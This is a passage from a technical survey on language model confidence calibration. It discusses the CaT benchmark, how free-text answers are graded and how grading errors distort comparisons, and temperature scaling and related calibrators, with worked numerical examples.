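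People who only have to accept or reject each answer may benefit more from discrimination than from calibration. Si and colleagues asked twenty people to judge whether a system's answers to 100 questions were right, with five people for each way of displaying confidence. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.46 with no confidence shown, 0.48 with raw confidence, 0.54 with temperature scaling, and 0.58 with a method that shows only 0 or 1, depending on whether earlier checkpoints of the model gave the same answer. That last method had an ECE of 33.1 points, against 4.7 for temperature scaling. The study shows that the lowest ECE need not lead to the best decisions, but it doesn't show that people prefer uncalibrated numbers in general, because the groups were small and a yes-or-no task favours a yes-or-no confidence.

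For withholding answers, the choice of metric depends on how the operator sets the threshold. If the operator can review a fixed share of answers by hand, the relevant metric is acc@q for that share. If the operator has promised a certain accuracy, it is cov@p, preferably with a bootstrap interval because cov@p can change abruptly. In both cases the operator can find the threshold by trial on the calibration set, and only the order of the confidences matters. AUROC is a fair summary when nobody has fixed the share or the target accuracy yet.

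A threshold derived from the points for right and wrong answers requires both calibration and discrimination. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and a withheld one scores 0. Showing an answer then gains points on average only if its probability of being right is above 0.8. Applied to the raw confidences, this rule shows the top four answers, three right and one wrong, for a total of −1. Withholding everything would have scored 0. A threshold of 0.9 would have earned 2 points, but the scoring gives no reason to choose it. The 0.8 rule works only if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work on confidence over meanings for measuring only discrimination, an omission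 that would lose points when the threshold is set this way.

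## The CaT benchmark and how answers are marked correct

All the measures so far require answers already marked right or wrong. Free-text answers must be marked in a separate step, and marking mistakes can change which calibrator looks best. Much of the evidence on calibrators comes from one benchmark, CaT (Calibration evaluaTion Benchmark), which Liu and colleagues presented with their calibrator LitCab at the 2024 ICLR conference.

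### Eight tasks at three lengths

| Task | What the model writes | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | a phrase | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| SciQ | a phrase | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| TriviaQA | a phrase | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| TruthfulQA | a sentence | 397 | 420 |
| WikiQA | a sentence | 1,040 | 293 |
| BioGen | a biography | 500 | 183 |
| WikiGen | a paragraph about an entity | 500 | 100 |
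| QAMPARI | a list of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 |

One of the phrase questions asks for the smallest prime number greater than 30, and the reference answer is 31. A sentence question from WikiQA asks how much a tablespoon of water is, and the reference answer gives 20 mL for an Australian tablespoon. One prompt for a longer text is to write a paragraph about the Beatles. QAMPARI differs from these because its questions have many short answers, such as the characters who first appeared in the game *Mega Man X*.

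TruthfulQA has no training set, so Liu and colleagues split its 817 questions into two parts. Many of the models they tested follow instructions poorly, so most prompts begin with worked examples. Phrase and sentence tasks use fifteen, while biographies and WikiGen paragraphs use five. The public repository, *Code and benchmark for LitCab*, lists data for every task except QAMPARI. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested their own calibrator on the same seven tasks in *HADEMIF* (2025).

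### Marking a short answer

For answers that are phrases or sentences, GPT-4 receives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. It outputs yes or no for whether the two answers mean the same thing, followed by an explanation. An answer counts as correct if it matches at least one reference answer.

GPT-4 therefore checks whether an answer matches the reference, not whether it is true. A model that gives 15 mL for the tablespoon is right in much of the world, but GPT-4 would probably mark it wrong. If a reference is false, an answer is marked correct only if it repeats the error.

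Simpler graders make more mistakes. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, though it accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A grader that accepts any answer containing the reference rejected 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

Many papers on confidence have used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share. The usual version (F1) is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts, and a common rule marks an answer right if it scores at least 0.3. Suppose the reference is "George Eliot" and a model writes "The novel Middlemarch was written by George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans". This correct answer scores 4/17, or 0.24, and is marked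 wrong. The wrong answer "George Sand" shares one of its two words with the reference, so it scores 0.5 and is marked right.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this ROUGE rule with a language model judge (GPT-4o mini) on 200 answers, each marked by three people. Both methods caught about 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary data.

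### Marking a paragraph claim by claim

A biography might make twenty claims, some true and some false, so Liu and colleagues score each claim separately, in four steps, rather than giving the whole text a single mark. Suppose a model writes "The Beatles formed in Liverpool in 1962", which has the right city but the wrong year.

1. **Extract the claims.** GPT-3.5 splits the paragraph into independent facts, here the city and the year. It can miss a claim, merge two, or separate "he" from the name it refers to. *DeepFact* (2026), which deals with long research reports, avoids some of this by keeping each sentence as written and giving the checker the whole report as context.
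2. **Find each claim in the text.** GPT-3.5 picks out the words that express the claim. Because it may rephrase them, Liu and colleagues then take the sentence of the paragraph that shares the longest string with its output. Both Beatles claims come from one sentence, so they get the same confidence, and no ranking can put the true one above the false one.
3. **Compute the confidence.** This is the sequence confidence of the matched text, which can hide one doubtful token, as it can in a short answer. Each probability also depends on everything the model has already written, so an early mistake can make a later one that agrees with it more probable.
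4. **Check the claim.** A search component retrieves Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4 decides whether they support the claim. A true claim counts as wrong if Wikipedia omits it or the search misses the passage, and a passage about a namesake can mislead the check in either direction. Liu and colleagues report that the choice of search component made no significant difference.

*DeepFact* has a separate label, "inconclusive", for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. CaT counts such claims as incorrect, which makes a model that writes about obscure people look less accurate and more overconfident than it is. Marking QAMPARI answers requires no search, because each claim is a list item that can be checked against a reference list.

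### What marking errors do to a comparison

Random errors are the least harmful kind. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive what happens to AUROC if a grader flips each mark with probability p:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough data the methods' ranking stays the same. The formula holds when right and wrong answers are equally common. If only 10% of answers are right, half of those marked right are wrong, and the same noise lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.65.

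Marking correct answers wrong can reverse a comparison between two methods. Suppose one method gives a correct answer a confidence of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, but if the grader marks the answer wrong, they become 0.81 and 0.36, and the better confidence looks worse. Exact match makes only this kind of error in the test above, so it favours whichever method gives the misjudged answers lower confidence.

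The damage is greater if the same marks also form the calibration set. A calibrator fitted to marks from a grader that rejects correct answers will learn to give confidences that are too low. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a classifier on deliberately corrupted labels. With clean labels, its mean confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy, and with 20% of the labels wrong at random it was 12.3 points below. With 10% wrong, the ECE was 6.4%, close to the 7.0% with clean labels, although overconfidence had turned into underconfidence. The corrupted labels were used both to train the classifier and to fit the temperature, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also had only one run per noise level.

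### Answer length

A shared bias between the grader and the confidence method is a more awkward problem. ROUGE-L and the product of the token probabilities both fall as an answer gets longer. If the grader marks a correct long answer wrong and the method also scored it low, the method gets credit for detecting an error that did not exist.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four datasets and four models. The ranking of the methods depended on the grader. Language-model judges agreed best with human marks on 450 answers, and they were also the least biased by answer length.

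*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE with a language model judge as graders of Mistral 7B's answers to Natural Questions. The methods include perplexity, which is 1 divided by the sequence confidence and so ranks answers the same way, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples differ in meaning. With ROUGE as the grader, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 and semantic entropy 0.836. With the language model as judge, the figures were 0.584 and 0.729. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but this is relative to the lower value; relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%. In another test, duplicating sentences in the answers raised AUROC under ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any facts.

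Answer length may still contain some information about correctness. Santilli and colleagues found that length alone ranked last among the methods when a language model judged the answers. *The Illusion of Progress*, which also used a language model as the judge, found length weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, but for Mistral it had an average AUROC of 0.693, ahead of perplexity at 0.635. The value of length seems to depend on the model, and it is easy to include as a baseline.

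CaT avoids the worst of this by using GPT-4 and a length-normalised confidence, but relying on one judge with one prompt still adds noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge the standard deviation of AUROC can reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four varied judges roughly halves it, and using more than about ten adds little. They recommend computing AUROC separately for each judge and averaging the results. They also show that selecting a favourable grader can make a method look much better. Perplexity was among the three best methods in 12.5% of cases under the averaged judges, and in 44.4% when they picked the grader that gave it the best result.

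### Correcting for a known error rate

People can mark a small sample to measure how often a judge errs. If the judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and m is the accuracy it reports, then the true accuracy is

$$a = \frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

With t = 0.95, f = 0.10 and a reported accuracy of 0.695, the true accuracy is 0.70. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds this correction reliable for averages, but recommends methods that combine human and machine marks more efficiently and give narrower intervals. When there are few human marks, the estimates of t and f are poor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts both rates to a plausible range. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

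The same approach works for ECE. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), wrong labels change the accuracy of each bin but not its mean confidence, so correcting ECE requires only the average label error rate in each bin. This rate may well differ between bins, because answers with low confidence tend to come from harder questions, where a judge may also err more. If so, using a single pair of error rates for the whole test set would correct some bins wrongly.

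### Sampling error

Even perfect marks leave the luck of which questions are in the test set. If n answers each have probability p of being right, the standard error of their accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Acc@50 on 1,000 questions is calculated from 500 answers. At an accuracy near 0.3, the standard error is about 0.02, so a 95% interval extends about 0.04 to either side. For WikiQA's 293 questions, acc@50 is calculated from 146 answers, and the standard error is about 0.04 at an accuracy near 0.6. The standard error may be slightly larger, because all of Liu and colleagues' acc@50 values for WikiQA are multiples of 1/121, which suggests that they scored 243 questions.

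Many published gaps are no larger than this. On SciQ, acc@50 is 0.764 for the original Llama 2 7B, 0.762 with LitCab and 0.760 with HADEMIF, so the three differ by one or two answers in 500. On Natural Questions, LitCab raises acc@50 from 0.288 to 0.300, a gain of six answers.

Comparing methods on the same answers is more precise than these standard errors imply, because the only answers that affect the difference are those that one method ranks in its top half and the other doesn't. If two methods share 400 of their top 500 answers, at an accuracy near 0.3, the standard error of the difference is about 0.013, against 0.029 for two independent test sets. Published tables don't give the overlap, so readers can't do this calculation. Zhou and colleagues also took some of their baseline figures from Liu and colleagues' paper. If GPT-4 changed between the two sets of marks, part of the gap between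 methods could come from the grader.

A model that knows little about a subject tends to get several claims about it wrong together, so claims from the same paragraph provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims. Suppose WikiGen's 100 test paragraphs contain 20 claims each, with a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same paragraph. The variance of an average over the claims is then 2.9 times what it would be if they were independent, and the 2,000 claims provide only as much evidence as about 690 independent ones. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole paragraphs.

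### Results for older models

Liu and colleagues also used CaT to compare open models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters to LLaMA with 30 billion. They say they compared seven models but report results for eight. These models are now mainly of historical interest.

They conclude that within a family, larger models are better calibrated on phrases but not necessarily on longer answers. LLaMA's average ECE on the three phrase tasks fell from 0.136 at 7B to 0.124 at 13B and 0.109 at 30B. But the drop at 30B came mostly from TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions the 30B model had the highest ECE of the three, at 0.169. On WikiGen, ECE rose with size, from 0.102 to 0.165.

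GPT-2 XL had lower calibration error than most of the larger models, with an ECE of 0.045 on Natural Questions. Its accuracy on the half of its answers it was most confident in (acc@50) was only 0.062, so it was nearly always wrong, and its confidence was similarly low. If the other half was no more accurate, its overall accuracy was between 3.1% and 6.2%. Giving every answer a confidence equal to that overall accuracy, which is the best constant choice, would have had a Brier score between 0.030 and 0.058. GPT-2 XL's Brier score was 0.055, so its confidence may have been no more useful than a constant.

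The evidence that Vicuna is worse calibrated than LLaMA-13B is stronger. Its ECE was higher on seven of the eight tasks, for example 0.244 against 0.117 on SciQ. The exception is QAMPARI, where three of Vicuna's four values match LLaMA-30B's, which may be a copying error. On TruthfulQA, Vicuna was more accurate among its most confident answers (0.552 against 0.362) but worse calibrated.

### Question sets now in use

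*HalluLens* (2025) describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning that strong models score too high on them to be distinguished. It suggests replacing them with SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that is supported by evidence and should not change over time.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA had wrong reference answers and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and added acceptable ranges for numerical answers. They also ran the automatic grader ten times on each response and read the responses it marked least consistently. In a typical case, a model answered 180 stars an hour when the reference was 200.

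Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that three leading models of the time had all answered wrongly. This leaves room for models' scores to improve, but it also removes questions on which high confidence was justified. Models, especially those three and their close relatives, may therefore look more overconfident on SimpleQA Verified than on questions not filtered this way.

Both versions mark answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, so a model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right scores about 0.56. Researchers measuring calibration must also decide how to treat unattempted questions. If they drop them, a model that declines hard questions faces an easier test than one that answers everything. In that case, they should at least still calculate coverage as a share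 of all questions.

Two 2026 papers use SimpleQA Verified. *Thomson* (2026) pairs it with FACTS Grounding, in which three language models judge whether 860 long responses stay within the supplied documents. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measures calibration on SimpleQA Verified, Chinese SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

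## Temperature scaling and its relatives

The simplest calibrator for a language model is a single number. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature T before softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In the *Middlemarch* example, "George", "Mary" and "Charlotte" had logits of 3.0, 2.3 and 1.2 and probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and at T = 0.5 they become 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers confidence, and one below 1 sharpens it. "George" remains the most probable answer at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order.

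Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by T, so the method also works without the logits. But it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Many commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, which makes the calculation approximate.

### Fitting the temperature

The usual way to choose T is to minimise the negative log likelihood on the calibration set. If the right token at position i is y_i, the loss is

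$$L(T) = -\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(T)$$

Suppose the three logits above occur at ten positions, and the top token is right five times, the next one three times and the last one twice. The loss is smallest at a temperature of about 1.91, where the probabilities are 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19. These are close to the observed frequencies, though no single temperature can match all three exactly. The average loss falls from 1.078 to 1.032, and no set of probabilities could bring it below 1.030.

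At the best temperature, the average logit of the right tokens (2.43 in this example) equals the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities. Many other probability assignments also meet this condition. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) proves that temperature scaling gives the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the condition allows.

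T is easy to find. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the search as a convex problem. Strictly, the loss is convex in 1/T rather than T, but in either form it has no local minimum where a search could get stuck short of the best value. Fitting a single parameter also carries little risk of overfitting. But with only one parameter, temperature scaling does poorly when no temperature gives the correction the model needs, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out.

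For language models, the log loss measures the probability assigned to the tokens of a reference answer, not whether the model's own answer is correct. After "George El", the token "iot" is nearly certain whether or not the model can identify the book's author. Fitting the temperature averages the loss over these easy tokens and the few that determine whether the answer is correct, so the fitted temperature can calibrate token probabilities well and still leave confidence in the answers miscalibrated.

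### Rescaling the final confidence

Another family of calibrators leaves the tokens alone and corrects the finished confidence c, using the marks of right and wrong. Platt scaling does this with its S-shaped curve, which has a fitted slope a and shift b. A common choice of input is the log-odds of the confidence:

$$s = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) calls temperature scaling a single-parameter extension of Platt scaling. In a two-class classifier, it is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Without the shift b, it can't change a confidence of 0.5 or move any other confidence across 0.5, so it can't correct a model that gives 0.6 to answers that are right 30% of the time. Temperature scaling over a whole vocabulary doesn't have this limit, because the top token's probability can fall almost to zero if there are enough other tokens.

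Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It looks for the values that best fit the marks y_i, on the sole condition that a higher original confidence never gets a lower new one:

$$\min_f \sum_i \bigl(f(c_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(c_i)\le f(c_j) \text{ whenever } c_i \le c_j$$

The standard algorithm goes through the answers from least to most confident, giving each a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Whenever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm pools the two and replaces both with their average. In the earlier example of ten answers, the right answer at 0.55 comes just before the wrong ones at 0.65 and 0.72, so all three get 1/3.

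The table shows these methods applied to the same ten answers, five of which are correct. The method in the second row applies a temperature to the log-odds of the final confidence, without b.

| Calibrator | 0.95 becomes | 0.75 becomes | 0.35 becomes | Mean confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.234 |
| Temperature of 1.93 on the log-odds | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.218 |
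| Platt scaling, a = 1.16, b = −1.28 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.187 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.133 |

Temperature scaling raises the lowest confidence even though the model is overconfident, because a temperature above 1 pulls every value towards 0.5. Isotonic regression has the best Brier score, but it was scored on the same ten answers it was fitted to, and ten answers are too few to justify a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. It needs far more data than Platt scaling and, like a lookup table, can give the same confidence to answers that originally had different ones.

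Venn-Abers prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej, measures how uncertain an isotonic fit is. For each new answer, it fits isotonic regression twice, adding the answer to the calibration set once as wrong and once as right. With the ten answers above, a new answer with confidence 0.80 gets 0.50 from the first fit and 0.75 from the second. If the new answer comes from the same source as the calibration set, the value from the fit that labeled it correctly is calibrated. Users don't know in advance which fit that is, so they either keep the two values as a range or combine them with a formula, which here gives 0.60. The range narrows as the calibration set grows.

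### Whether temperature can change a ranking

Applying a temperature to the logits never changes the order of the tokens at a given position in a text, so a model that always picks the most probable token keeps the same answers and the same accuracy. It can, however, change how different questions rank by confidence. Researchers often say that temperature scaling can't change rankings. Liu and colleagues say this of all post-processing methods, and give it as the reason such methods are unsuited to filtering out false answers. The claim is correct for Platt scaling with a positive slope.

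Take two questions with one-token answers. On question A the top token has a probability of 0.60, and 100 other tokens have 0.004 each. On question B there are only two candidates, at 0.55 and 0.45. A is ahead, 0.60 to 0.55. At T = 2 the top probabilities are about 0.11 for A and 0.53 for B, so the order has flipped. The formula for the top token's probability explains why:

$$p_1(T) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ge 2}(p_j/p_1)^{1/T}}$$

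A higher temperature raises the ratio of each competing token's probability to the top token's, and question A has a hundred of these ratios in its sum. The two questions swap order in the confidence ranking at only about T = 1.04.

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of multi-token answers even when each step has only two candidate tokens. Suppose sequence confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.55 then has a confidence of 0.74, just below the 0.75 of an answer with 0.75 at both steps. At T = 2, their confidences are 0.71 and 0.63, respectively.

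Reordering questions by confidence may help or hurt. A long tail of alternatives can mean that the model is highly uncertain which of a hundred names is right, in which case question A should have the lower confidence. It can also mean that there are many ways to start the same correct sentence. Because changing the temperature can reorder the questions, it can also change acc@q, cov@p and AUROC.

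In Liu and colleagues' results on the CaT benchmark, temperature scaling leaves Llama 2 7B's acc@50 and cov@p unchanged to three decimals on every task, with one exception. The original model's acc@50 on WikiGen is listed as 0.070, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because another table in the paper gives 0.876. Adding a temperature to LitCab also leaves both metrics unchanged. On BioGen the scaling moved ECE by 0.077, so the temperature can't have been close to 1, and it would be a strange coincidence if no answer had crossed any of the cut-offs.

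Liu and colleagues write that they scaled the logits before softmax. They may instead have rescaled the final sequence confidence, or copied the ranking measures from the unscaled results because they believed scaling couldn't change them. The instructions in *Code and benchmark for LitCab* don't cover the temperature step, so they can't be used to check. Whatever Liu and colleagues did, the identical values are poor evidence that applying a temperature to the logits preserves the order of answers.

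### Results on CaT

The effect on calibration itself was small on short answers and bad on long ones.

| Task | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.171 | 0.165 | 0.196 | 0.193 |
| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| TriviaQA | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.195 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.218 | 0.240 |
| WikiQA | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.212 | 0.222 |
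| BioGen | 0.169 | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| WikiGen | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.172 | 0.173 |
| QAMPARI | 0.290 | 0.303 | 0.228 | 0.273 |

Over the five tasks with phrase or sentence answers, average ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.112, with most of the drop coming from TriviaQA. The average Brier score on the same tasks rose slightly, from 0.206 to 0.210, so it is doubtful that the confidences improved overall. On TruthfulQA both measures got worse, and Liu and colleagues offer no reason. The calibration set there had only 397 questions.

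For the paragraph tasks they do give an explanation, although it is for LitCab combined with temperature scaling. Those tasks have no reference texts, so they fitted the temperature to the model's own output, which they say made overconfidence worse. The same should apply to temperature scaling alone, for which they used only claims that had been checked and found accurate. If the model wrote each claim by picking the most probable token every time, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, because nothing in the data penalizes higher confidence. If it sampled its tokens at T = 1, the best temperature for all of its claims together would be about 1, and keeping only the accurate ones would probably push it lower.

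The long-answer results therefore reflect the calibration set more than temperature scaling itself. A fair test would fit T to correctness labels for both true and false claims, for instance by minimising the Brier score of the claims' confidences. The same change might help with short answers, where the reference tokens are also a poor proxy for correctness.

### Retrieval systems, inside and outside the training domain

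Si and colleagues did fit the temperature to whether answers were right or wrong, and calibration error fell much further. They used an older system, unlike a chatbot, in which a retriever finds ten Wikipedia passages and a reader scores spans of words in them as possible answers. The reader is built on BERT, a model that encodes text but doesn't generate it. A softmax over the scores gives the confidence.

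They tried a joint version, which compares 100 spans, ten from each passage, by the sum of a passage score and two span scores, and a pipeline version, which picks the best passage first and compares only its ten spans. In both, the candidates may include no correct span or several, so the usual log loss doesn't apply. They instead chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on a development set from Natural Questions and used it unchanged on three other question sets. All figures below are percentages or percentage points, before and after scaling.

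| Test questions | Version | Accuracy | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | joint | 32.9 | 27.1 → 4.0 | 43.6 → 42.5 |
| Natural Questions | pipeline | 34.1 | 48.2 → 2.7 | 44.2 → 44.4 |
| TriviaQA | joint | 33.6 | 25.4 → 6.4 | 45.1 → 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | pipeline | 34.2 | 48.2 → 6.1 | 43.7 → 44.6 |
| HotpotQA | joint | 24.9 | 41.0 → 12.5 | 45.7 → 45.5 |
| HotpotQA | pipeline | 22.6 | 59.6 → 8.4 | 47.4 → 47.7 |
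| SQuAD | joint | 12.4 | 41.7 → 12.4 | 39.5 → 39.7 |
| SQuAD | pipeline | 12.2 | 62.7 → 13.5 | 41.4 → 43.9 |

ECE fell by at least 19 points in every row. The remaining error was smallest on Natural Questions and larger elsewhere, especially on HotpotQA and SQuAD, where the system is less accurate. This is expected, because a temperature fitted on data where a third of the answers are right stays the same on data where only an eighth are. In a more extreme test, Si and colleagues resampled their data so that 90% of the answers were right in the development set and 10% in the test set. The fitted temperature was then too low to be useful.

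MacroCE, which depends only on the difference between the mean confidence of right and wrong answers, hardly changed. For the joint version on Natural Questions, the averages in the paper imply that scaling lowered mean confidence from about 0.69 to 0.43 for right answers and from about 0.56 to 0.28 for wrong ones, so the difference went only from 0.13 to 0.15. On HotpotQA, all the scaled confidences were between 0.1 and 0.5.

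Si and colleagues conclude that low ECE doesn't mean calibration is useful, and they are right that temperature scaling did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. But they acknowledge that MacroCE penalises middling confidence even when it is justified. They also tuned the temperature on ECE, which improves whenever confidences gather around the average accuracy, so this objective may have encouraged the clustering they criticise. They don't report AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank answers regardless of scale.

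ConsCal, an alternative to temperature scaling, gives an answer a confidence of 1 if enough of five model versions saved during training agree on it, and 0 otherwise. For example, when asked who sang "You'll Be A Woman Soon" in *Pulp Fiction*, the model correctly answered Urge Overkill early in training but ended with Neil Diamond, who wrote and first recorded the song. Its raw confidence in the wrong answer was 0.93. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.58, and ConsCal lowered it to 0.

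In a comparison on Natural Questions, MacroCE (a measure of calibration error, so lower is better) was 44.5 without calibration, 42.5 with temperature scaling and 31.7 with ConsCal. On HotpotQA the figures were 46.2, 45.6 and 39.0. Training five separate models and counting their votes did almost as well as ConsCal on Natural Questions, at 32.2. Both methods use agreement between models, which can't be obtained by rescaling one model's scores. However, ConsCal needs versions of the model saved during training, which few users can access, and its confidence scores of 0 or 1 are badly calibrated as probabilities.

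### A temperature for every token

If one temperature is too crude, a calibrator can choose a different one for each example. *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (2022) describes an early version, in which a small network uses an example's logits to predict its temperature. The network outputs 1/T through a function that stays between 0 and 1, so T is always above 1 and the method can only lower confidence. *Thermometer* (2024) instead predicts one temperature for a new task.

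Adaptive temperature scaling, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets a temperature for every token position. A single transformer layer, the same kind of layer that language models are built from, reads the model's final hidden states h and outputs a number ψ for each position t:

$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}(z_t/T_t), \qquad \frac{1}{T_t} = e^{\psi_t(h)}$$

This can raise or lower confidence, and in principle it can treat the token that decides a fact differently from the tokens around it.

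Lamb and colleagues compared it with a single temperature in a 2026 AISTATS paper. They measured confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its wording. For each question, the model generates ten answers, and a second model groups those that imply each other, so that "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" fall into one cluster. The simplest confidence measure is the cluster's share of the ten answers. Another adds up the sequence confidences in each cluster and divides by the total over all clusters. In a smaller example with four answers, if three are Shylock, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth is Jessica, with 0.6, Shylock gets 0.75 by the share and 0.80 by the sum. They used seven such measures, five of them new.

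Changing the temperature here can change the final answer as well as its confidence. The model generates its ten answers at the chosen temperature, and a higher temperature makes them more varied and tends to spread them over more clusters. The final answer comes from the most confident cluster.

Lamb and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Ministral 8B Instruct. The models answered TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory, and SQuAD with the relevant passage in the prompt. For each question set, the researchers used about 60,000 questions for fitting, 2,000 for choosing settings and 2,000 for testing. For fitting, they tried both the log loss and selective smoothing, a loss that flattens the distribution wherever the model's top token is wrong.

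They also included a method they call Platt scaling, which applies a separate multiplier and shift to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. It differs greatly from the Platt scaling that fits a two-parameter curve to the final confidence. The table gives calibration error, computed with equal-mass bins, for the simplest confidence measure, the cluster's share. The fitted temperature is in brackets.

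| Model and questions | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T | Platt on logits | T per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 (1.26) | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 (2.00) | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 (1.38) | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 (1.80) | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 (2.41) | 0.314 | 0.315 |
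| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 (1.75) | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 (1.18) | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| Ministral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 (1.70) | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Ministral, SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 (1.09) | 0.090 | 0.112 |

When the models answer from memory, the single fitted temperature beats the per-token temperature in all six rows, usually by a wide margin. On SQuAD, where the models are right about 95% of the time and already well calibrated, the fitted temperature makes calibration slightly worse, or clearly worse for Ministral.

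Every fitted temperature is 1 or higher, so fitting never sharpens the models' output distributions, yet sharpening them with a fixed temperature of 0.5 appears to give far better calibration on TriviaQA and Natural Questions than leaving the temperature at 1. Lamb and colleagues don't comment on this discrepancy. Perhaps the labels of the two fixed temperatures were swapped. On TriviaQA, the fitted temperature for Ministral was exactly 1.00 with five of the seven measures, and with four of those five its calibration error is within 0.001 of the value labelled T = 0.5. If the labels are swapped, fitting the temperature improves on a temperature of 1 by less than the results suggest. For Llama on Natural Questions, the calibration error would fall from 0.158 to 0.057, which is still a large gain, and for Ministral on TriviaQA there would be no gain.

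Discrimination also improved in most cases. Lamb and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy, computed from the cluster shares, separates Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.853 with the fitted temperature, 0.843 with a temperature per token, 0.834 with the fixed temperature labelled 0.5, and 0.766 with the one labelled 1. On SQuAD, it was 0.780 with the fitted temperature and no more than 0.666 with any other method. With Ministral on Natural Questions, however, the fitted temperature gave a lower AUROC than the fixed one labelled 0.5 for five of the seven confidence measures.

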